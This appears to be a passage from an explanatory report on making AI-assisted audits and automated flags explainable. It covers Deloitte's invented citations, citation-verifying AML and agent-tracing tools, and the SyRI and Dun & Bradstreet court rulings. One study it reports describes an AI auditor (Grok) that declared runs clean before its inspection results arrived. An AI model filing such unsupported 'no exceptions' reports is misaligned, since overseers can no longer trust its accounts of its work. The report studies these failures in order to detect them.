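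The contract was worth A$440,000. Letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that it asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Finance officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), an Australian political party. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February 2026.

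A similar problem came up in 2026 with a Deloitte report on merging universities in Western Australia. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes AI-invented references and totals that did not add up. According to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, the state suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months.

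Neither report was a financial audit. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a statement that accompanied the welfare report, describes the work as advisory and outside the Australian auditing standards. But the welfare report's errors show three ways in which a citation can fail:

- **The source may not exist.** The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote.
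- **The source may not support the claim.** The report used an article by Terry Carney to justify design principles for the software. Carney did write an article in that issue of the journal, but under a different title. According to a journalist who questioned the department, it argues against excessive conditions on welfare.
- **The source may not have influenced the conclusion.** Chris Rudge, the researcher who found the errors, said the report's authors had cited academics' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it, as Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* relates. If so, even an accurate citation would tell a reader nothing about how they reached their recommendations.

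In an audit, the sources are mostly the client's own records. Frummet, Slany and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Information Retrieval in the Audit Domain*, propose connecting each revenue entry to its sales contracts, delivery records and approvals, so that auditors can follow the chain. For the £480,000 entry, the finding that revenue is too high should link to the delivery note dated 4 January. The link could fail if the note is missing from the file, if it belongs to another order, or if the auditor reached the conclusion before opening it.

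### A system that has to cite its evidence

Banks use software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering, and investigators decide which alerts to pursue. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, designed a system that recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert. It works in five steps:

1. **Retrieve the evidence.** The system searches the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the transactions, the details of the alert and similar past cases. It filters them by criteria such as customer and date, ranks what is left by relevance, and puts the best items into an evidence bundle.
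2. **Label each item.** Every item has a stable identifier, like the contract segments in the FRC's example, along with its source type and date.
3. **Write the recommendation.** A language model gives its recommendation and reasons. Every paragraph must cite at least one identifier, and the model must list contradicting or missing evidence separately.
4. **Verify the reply.** Software called a verifier checks that each cited identifier is in the bundle and that amounts and dates match the evidence. If a check fails, the system tells the model what is wrong and asks for a corrected reply.
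5. **Change the evidence and try again.** In a counterfactual check, the system changes a fact or removes a cited item, then reruns the case. If the recommendation really depended on that evidence, the recommendation and the reasons should change accordingly.

For the £480,000 entry, the bundle might contain the ledger row as L1, the delivery note as D2 and the contract as C3. The model could write that the goods left after the year end and cite D2. The verifier would confirm that D2 exists and that the date matches. The counterfactual check would change the delivery date to 30 December and test whether the model still classified the sale as late.

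Torres and colleagues compared the full system with a language model alone and with a version that had retrieval but no counterfactual checks. They used two main measures of citation quality. Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the bundle. Evidence support is the share of sentences in the explanation whose cited evidence contains the names and figures in that sentence.

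| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Suitable response when a cited item disappears | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Rate of invented policy claims | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
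| Share of suspicious alerts escalated | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in citations. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the model working alone saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions, with no bundle to cite from. It isn't clear what its valid citations referred to. It also isn't clear why 2% of the full system's citations were still invalid, since the verifier is supposed to reject any reply with an invented identifier.

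Evidence support is a weaker test than it sounds. Suppose the model writes, "The company delivered the £480,000 order before the year end," and cites D2, the delivery note. If the note contains the amount, the sentence could pass even though the note is dated after the year end. A correct sentence could also fail, for example if it gives a total of £480,000 but the records show only two invoices for £240,000 each.

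In the full system, about one sentence in eight failed even this lenient test. If the failures were spread at random, an eight-sentence explanation would pass in full only about 36% of the time (0.88 to the eighth power). So a reviewer who checks one citation and finds it sound has little assurance about the rest.

Almost all of the full system's citations were real, but nearly half of the alerts it escalated were not suspicious. An investigator could find every cited record in such a case and still conclude that the customer had done nothing wrong.

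The removal test comes closest to measuring whether evidence influenced the conclusion. When an item of evidence was removed, the full system stopped citing it and adjusted its reasons or recommendation as expected in 76% of cases. But the system's counterfactual checks were designed to encourage this behaviour, so some improvement was likely.

The test can mislead when two items show the same thing. If both the delivery note and the carrier's receipt are dated 4 January, the model should reach the same conclusion when a tester removes only one of them. The tester would have to remove both to find out whether the delivery date mattered.

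All the data in the experiment was synthetic. The main dataset contains over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, which its creators generated from a statistical model of a real bank's records. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. They wrote the policy documents themselves and generated the notes on past cases automatically, so the evidence was probably much tidier than a bank's. They do not name the language models or report how many alerts were in the test, and they leave expert review of the explanations to future work. The results are a good argument for checking citations automatically, but a bank or audit firm shouldn't expect the same scores on its own files.

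### When the conclusion depends on many steps

The money-laundering system reads a bundle and writes a reply. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a longer task by itself, such as opening files, running code and writing a report. Its sources can include files it made during the task.

Suppose an agent compares a year's revenue entries with the company's delivery records and reports that twelve sales belong in the following year. It cites a table it produced, which lists the twelve sales. But if the agent matched deliveries to sales by customer instead of by order number, some of the twelve may be wrong. To check them, the reader needs the code and the two files the agent used, not just the table.

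Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool for tracing an agent's claims in this way. It runs alongside the agent and organises the session into three layers:

- **Trace records** preserve what happened, including messages, commands, results and times. The tool also keeps an unchanged copy of the session transcript.
- **Evidence nodes** group closely related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have their own nodes.
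- **Workflow nodes** group the evidence into phases of work, such as inspecting data, running an analysis, checking it and making a claim.

Labelled links connect the nodes. In the example, the script *uses* the ledger and the delivery file and *produces* the table, which *supports* the claim about twelve sales. If the agent recounted the sales by another method, a *checked by* link would lead from the table to the recount. A reviewer can start at the claim and work backwards, opening the files and commands along the way.

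Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sessions with a coding agent that used GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, so it changed the script and ran it again. The final report and plot linked back to the failed run, the repair, the successful run and a table of missing values that could have affected the averages.

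In the other session, the agent added a function to a software library. After the function passed its tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing inputs, added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. The trace showed which test covered which behaviour, which someone could not tell from only the finished code and a message that the tests had passed. Similarly, an auditor wants to know whether a "completed" check covered every revenue entry or only the manual ones.

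The links are less reliable than the records they point to. Ordinary software extracts the trace records by fixed rules, but another language model groups them and labels what supports what. Kim and colleagues warn that these groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A *supports* link is therefore a suggestion about where to look, and the reviewer still has to open the table. The two demonstrations don't show whether people find more errors with the tool than with an ordinary log.

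### Findings that lead to a step in the log

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested how well an AI auditor could point to the evidence for its findings. They simulated companies in which several AI agents share the work. In one simulation, customer-service agents could pay compensation to the same customer. During one run, four agents each made a payment within their own limit, but the payments totaled $54.99, above the company's $40 cap.

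The AI auditor read the logs of 100 runs. In 44 of them, the agents had committed the failure that the simulation was meant to provoke. For each finding, the auditor had to complete a structured report that identified where the failure began, how it spread, which rule the agents broke and which steps in the log proved it. The auditor could also run a check on the report before submitting it.

A citation counted as resolvable if it identified an existing step, quoted it exactly, and matched the log on any connection between agents that it mentioned. A finding counted only if all of its evidence passed. The researchers then ran the same model on the same logs with a short free-text prompt, and tried the structured procedure with three other models.

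| Model | Report | Intended failures found, of 44 | Findings with resolvable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Structured | 44 | 80 of 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 44 | 42 of 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Structured | 44 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Structured | 41 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Structured | 18 | 21 of 28 |

The structured procedure made GPT-5.6 Sol's findings much easier to look up, but it did not help the model find more of the intended failures. The report format may not account for all of the improvement, because the free-text version also lacked the investigation tools and the check before submission. A finding with an unresolvable citation could still be correct. The free-text reports often quoted the logs, so a patient reader could have searched for many of the passages.

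Grok's results show why the log matters even when a tool reports no problems. Grok produced 97 valid reports out of 100 but filed no finding in 72 of the runs. Its command log shows that it issued commands to inspect the evidence, then declared runs clean before the results arrived. This would not be visible in a properly completed report. An audit team that relies on a tool's "no exceptions" result should check that the tool read the data.

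Ma and colleagues first check whether a finding's citations resolve, then whether the cited steps establish the failure and its effect. In a later set of runs, they reviewed 30 findings that went beyond the intended failures. They accepted 28 as real risks or operational failures and classed the other two as leads because the evidence didn't establish any material effect. Those two are more like flags than audit findings. The researchers were judging their own system, so an independent review might have been stricter.

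A citation can also lead to a genuine record that is wrong. In another of the simulations, a finance manager was inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A summary did not mention that approval was missing, the sales database then recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted.

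An auditor who traced the email back to the database would find a real entry that seemed to support it, but would discover the mistake only if the trail went back to the committee's decision. For the £480,000 entry, a "delivery confirmed" summary cannot replace the delivery note, especially if another AI agent wrote the summary.

### What to keep so that someone can repeat the work

A reader who wants to repeat an agent's work needs more than the sources it cited. The log should also preserve the following:

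| Record | What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | The exact ledger export and documents, with the date of each | The client may correct a delivery date, so the same query gives a different answer |
| Model version | The exact version and settings, and the version of any other software | An update may change which entries the agent examines |
| Prompts | All instructions, including hidden ones, and the evidence supplied to the model | A reader can't tell whether someone told the agent to ignore small differences |
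| Tool calls | Every search, query and script, with its output and time, including failures | A skipped or failed check may look like a successful one |
| Human edits | The original reply, each change, who made it and why | A reader can't tell whether the agent or the auditor wrote a conclusion |

A file's name doesn't prove that the file is the one the agent read. A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one figure almost certainly changes the hash, so a second auditor can use it to check that two copies are identical. Ma and colleagues recorded a hash for an outside collection of logs they tested and the random seed they used to choose a sample. They also kept duplicate attempts in the run history.

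An auditor can use these records to rerun the agent's queries and scripts or the language model itself. Queries and scripts rerun on the same data should normally give the same results, but the model may choose different queries or write a different conclusion. The auditor can therefore use the original tool calls to check each step without needing the model to repeat them.

Deloitte gave the tool a complete source list to format, so a reviewer with a simple log of that list and the tool's reply could have compared the two and questioned any book that appeared only in the reply. This check would have required no knowledge of welfare law. When Deloitte later corrected the report, it sent the department marked-up copies showing the revisions, but by then the invented sources had been public for weeks.

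Detailed logs also create copies of confidential records. In the money-laundering system, each item of evidence has a label that controls who may see it, and the software retrieves only the items the user has permission to view. An audit firm would need similar controls on the log, since prompts and outputs can contain the same bank details as the original documents.

### Evidence from the wrong case

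Even a complete log may cite the wrong evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) gave a language model evidence from another case to see what it would do.

The experiment used 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. The model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote reports on each passage, identifying who had to do what and citing evidence. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions and the model the same and changed only the package of evidence. Ten kinds of package produced 600 reports in total.

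Some packages contained key sentences from the passage. Others contained internal data from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, recorded as it processed the passage. This data included labels for patterns of activity, such as "transparency", and words the model was tending to predict at intermediate stages. In the swapped version, the internal data came from a different passage, and Qwen received no notice of the swap.

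Human reviewers wrote their own account of each passage before seeing the reports, then scored the reports for four of the packages on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except misuse, which covers relying on irrelevant evidence or reading too much into it.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
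| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal data | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal data from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With the wrong data, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning they were mostly right about the passage but cited evidence unrelated to it. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. For example, one report correctly identified the duty of confidentiality in a passage about confidentiality and complaint handling, but cited data about transparency from another case.

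The reports could be right because Qwen still had access to the passage. Similarly, a model could flag the £480,000 sale as possibly recorded too early from the ledger row alone, then cite another customer's delivery note. If the sale was in fact recorded too early, a reviewer who checked only the conclusion would miss the bad citation.

A check that each citation exists would miss it too, because the wrong evidence was in the package and had proper identifiers. Counting citations wouldn't help either. Reports with the wrong internal data cited an average of 9.65 items, almost as many as the 10.13 in reports with the right data. Reports based on key sentences cited only 3.87 on average and were much better grounded.

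With the wrong evidence, average correctness was about one point lower than with internal data from the right case, although the two packages looked alike. The irrelevant material seems to have made the conclusions worse in at least some reports, so Qwen was not simply adding references to conclusions it had already reached from the passage.

The count of 39 could have been much lower if reviewers had been slightly stricter. Every report with swapped data scored 5 for misuse, as expected, since any reliance on that data was a mistake. The count therefore depends on the correctness scores, where 39 reports scored exactly 4 and 20 scored 3. In a smaller test, two reviewers scoring the same reports gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, though they were usually within a point of each other.

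Both models were also very small by current standards. Qwen 2.5 7B has about seven billion parameters (adjustable values), and Gemma 2 2B has about two billion. A stronger model might detect more mismatches, and Yoo suggests repeating the test with another model or a stricter prompt. The experiment did not test whether human auditors would notice the mismatches.

Swapped delivery notes should be easier to catch than swapped labels such as "transparency", which could fit many policies. A delivery note usually has a customer's name and an order number that software can compare with the ledger. The risk is probably greater with documents that look alike, such as monthly invoices to the same customer or standard contracts that differ in one clause.

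The method carries over to financial audits, though the error rates may not. A firm could first run its tool on the correct documents for sales where the firm already knows the answer. It could then replace a delivery note with one from another order while keeping the identifier D2. The citation would still lead to a document, but if the tool kept using it to support the delivery date, it would have failed to detect that the note belonged to another sale.

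To test whether the delivery evidence influenced the tool's conclusion, the firm could restore the right note and change its date from 4 January to 30 December. It would also have to change the date on the carrier's receipt and in any other record. If the tool still concluded that the goods left after the year end, the delivery evidence had probably not determined its conclusion. The firm should run both tests several times.

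## When the person flagged asks for the reasons

Auditors must keep a file that another experienced auditor can follow, but the person whose record is flagged may never see that file or even know about the flag. For example, a Dutch government system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) flagged people for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. In February 2020, the Hague District Court found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes what the system did, as far as the judges could find out.

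### How SyRI selected people

Public bodies such as municipalities, benefits agencies and the tax administration could form a group and ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI on their combined records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, pensions and fines. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

Each project had two phases:

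1. A separate agency combined the records, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran them through a risk model. It then decoded the records of everyone the model had marked as an increased risk and sent them to the ministry.
2. Analysts at the labour inspectorate looked at these records more closely and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the bodies in the group.

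A risk report flagged a person but did not establish that they had committed fraud. It could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person concerned. People could ask to see what the register held on them, but they would first have to suspect it held something.

The State told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, more for less probable ones, and excluded anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. The total therefore depended partly on rarity, as an anomaly score does. Published examples of indicators included a bank account known to the tax administration but not to social services, and several vehicles registered to one person within a short time.

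### What the State kept secret

The State did not disclose the risk model, the full list of indicators or the data used in each project. It withheld the model and indicators even from the court, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The judges therefore could not check the State's claim that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts. They assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

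A coalition of civil society groups had brought the case, and the court rejected several of their arguments. It agreed with the State that fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, however, an interference with private life must also be proportionate. The court found too few safeguards to conclude that this one was, for three main reasons:

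- **People could not defend themselves.** It was difficult to see how anyone could contest a risk report without knowing how the model worked. People whose data went through SyRI without producing a report could not check that the processing was justified either.
- **Nobody outside could check for bias.** The government had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk that it would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The analysts' review did not remove this concern, because their method of selection was secret too.
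- **Nobody independent reviewed a project in advance.** Each public body judged whether its own data was necessary, but no outsider considered all the linked files together. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

The court objected to SyRI's secrecy combined with the absence of safeguards to compensate for it. It lacked the information to decide whether SyRI was biased or inaccurate. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people they represented, but it refused to order the State to release the models from two projects, which the claimants could seek through the administrative courts. The judgment is therefore strong authority against secrecy without outside checks, but it gives little support for publishing every fraud indicator.

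### What a flagged person can use

Suppose a benefits office uses a similar points system with a cut-off of 7, and flags a claimant who scores 11. The points are invented:

| Indicator | Source | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account not declared to social services | Tax records | 6 |
| Several vehicles registered within a few months | Vehicle register | 3 |
| Two lock-up garages | Property records | 2 |

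An auditor of this system would want to know whether the firm or agency had tested the indicators, which version of the model produced the score and what kinds of fraud it misses. The claimant mainly needs to know why she was flagged. If the savings belong to her mother and she only manages the account, a letter from the bank could settle the matter, but she won't know to send one unless someone tells her that the account led to the flag.

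She could not learn that from the score of 11, and she could not learn from the full formula where the information came from. A more useful explanation would be: "Tax records show a savings account in your name that you did not declare. Without it, we would not have selected you." The second sentence is accurate because without the account her score would fall to 5, below the cut-off. Without the vehicles or the garages, it would still be above the cut-off, at 8 or 9. She also needs to know whom to contact, by when, and whether her payments will continue in the meantime.

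The claimant may know things that aren't in the agency's records, so telling her why she was flagged can improve the investigation as well as protect her. An auditor gets similar information by asking the accounts staff about a strange entry.

Privacy law can also shorten the evidence trail. Audit firms keep their files for years, but the SyRI rules gave officials four weeks after the analysis to destroy the data of people who scored as an increased risk but did not end up in a risk report. Deletion limits how long the government holds sensitive data, but it also makes it harder to find out later whether the model repeatedly picked out the wrong people.

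### What counts as an explanation

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since ruled on what people can ask to know about an automated decision. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned credit scoring, not fraud detection or auditing. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

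The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information to a woman identified as CK. The company had already told her mainly that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy protected anything further. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

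An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged them, a second Austrian court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against other cases.

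The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, however complicated the calculation was. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

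The words "actually applied" in effect require faithfulness, although the court did not use that term. A plausible reason that did not affect the score would not satisfy this requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet had produced one result for the phone company and a different one for CK, it would have to explain the difference.

The judgment does not mention SHAP or any other explanation method. A table of SHAP shares could show which data mattered, but not necessarily what would have changed the result, as with the late hour of the £480,000 entry. An explanation that describes a change that would have altered the result avoids this problem, but it can still be useless to the person, for example if she is told that she would have passed had she been ten years older. That might, however, reveal a reason to complain of age discrimination.

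Under the judgment, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

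### When the law covers a flag

The GDPR protects people, not companies. The right in CK's case also depends on Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If an official investigates a flag properly and bases the decision on the evidence, the flag will often fall outside Article 22.

An official's involvement does not settle whether a decision is automated, though. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The same reasoning might cover a benefits office that almost always stops payments after a high score, but the Court did not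 decide that. The Hague District Court left open whether a SyRI risk report fell under Article 22, but found that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a more basic right to see the data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct. This right applies whether or not a decision was automated, and it could be enough for the claimant to discover the savings account. EU countries can restrict these rights by law, including for taxation and social security, but any restriction must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right.

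The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, in Article 86. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, describes it as a right to learn a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The right still applies when a person made the decision with the system's help, so Article 86 fits flags better than Article 22 of the GDPR does.

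It applies only to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Tax checks are less likely to qualify, because the Act's recitals exclude systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category. Auditing a company's accounts is not on the list. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply:

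| Situation | GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision | Article 86, once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops a benefit automatically | Yes, unless a valid law restricts it | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| An official investigates a benefit flag, then decides | Usually no, unless the official relies heavily on the score | Probably, if the output contributed to the decision |
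| A tax office selects a return for checking | Usually no | Probably not |
| An audit tool flags a company's £480,000 entry | No, because it makes no decision about a person | No |
| An employer dismisses the accountant mainly because of a tool's score | Possibly | Possibly, if the tool is meant to evaluate staff |

The accountant in the last row could have rights that the company lacks. A ledger entry often identifies who posted it, so it can be both company data and personal data.

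It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its official text on EUR-Lex postpones the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, which, read literally, already applies. But it does postpone the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so Article 86 may not cover any systems until December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), written by lawyers, gives the December 2027 date for the duties of both providers and users of these systems.

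Under the amended rules, a high-risk system already in use on that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency could therefore run an old, unchanged tool for more than two years after the new rules begin. The GDPR continues to apply throughout, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so it is the safer basis for a request in late 2026.

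### Giving reasons without helping people evade detection

The Dutch State's worry about evasion had some basis. Someone who knows that the model counts vehicles can register the next one in a relative's name. Auditors have the same problem, and international standards require them to include some unpredictability in their tests for fraud. If the manager behind the £480,000 entry had known that a tool flagged manual entries above £400,000, he or she could easily have avoided the flag by making two entries of £240,000.

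The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would have to disclose. The categories of data that SyRI could use were already public, and so were some indicators. Telling the claimant which account appears under her name would reveal little more to a fraudster. The points and the cut-off are more sensitive, because they show how much someone can do without being flagged.

Individual explanations can still reveal how the model works if enough people compare them. An adviser who has seen fifty letters, each with the fact that would have changed the result, might work out most of the important indicators. The agency could leave out the exact points or change the weights between projects. It could also delay explaining a flag until investigators have secured the records they need, provided it gives the explanation before it stops anyone's payments.

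Random checks would make evasion less rewarding. If an agency investigates 2% of claimants at random each year, someone who avoids every indicator still has almost a 10% chance of being investigated within five years (1 − 0.98⁵). The results would also show whether the model finds more fraud than random selection does, and whether it flags some groups too often. But more innocent people would face an investigation.

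Disclosure to a court is another partial solution. EU rules on trade secret cases let judges restrict documents and hearings to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The judge can then publish the ruling with the secret passages removed. A government's fraud indicators are not trade secrets unless they have commercial value, so an agency may need a separate legal basis to use a similar procedure. If the agency bought the tool from a software company, the Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets would be directly relevant to the vendor's objections.

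A court usually gets involved only after someone complains, which does little for people who don't know they were flagged. An independent reviewer could examine the whole model before each project, test the indicators on past cases, check for bias and ask whether the agency needs all the data. Data protection authorities can already demand the information they need, and their staff must keep it confidential. The Dutch authority supervised SyRI only in general terms and afterwards, and the State's reasons for not assessing the privacy risks of each project did not persuade the Hague court. There had been only about five projects since the legislation took effect.

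A reviewer with full access to the model would not know that the savings belonged to the claimant's mother, and the claimant could not tell from one letter whether the model flagged immigrants more often than other people with similar records. An agency that keeps its indicators secret should therefore give the reviewer the whole model. It should give the claimant the specific records that led to her flag, and enough time to correct them before it decides.
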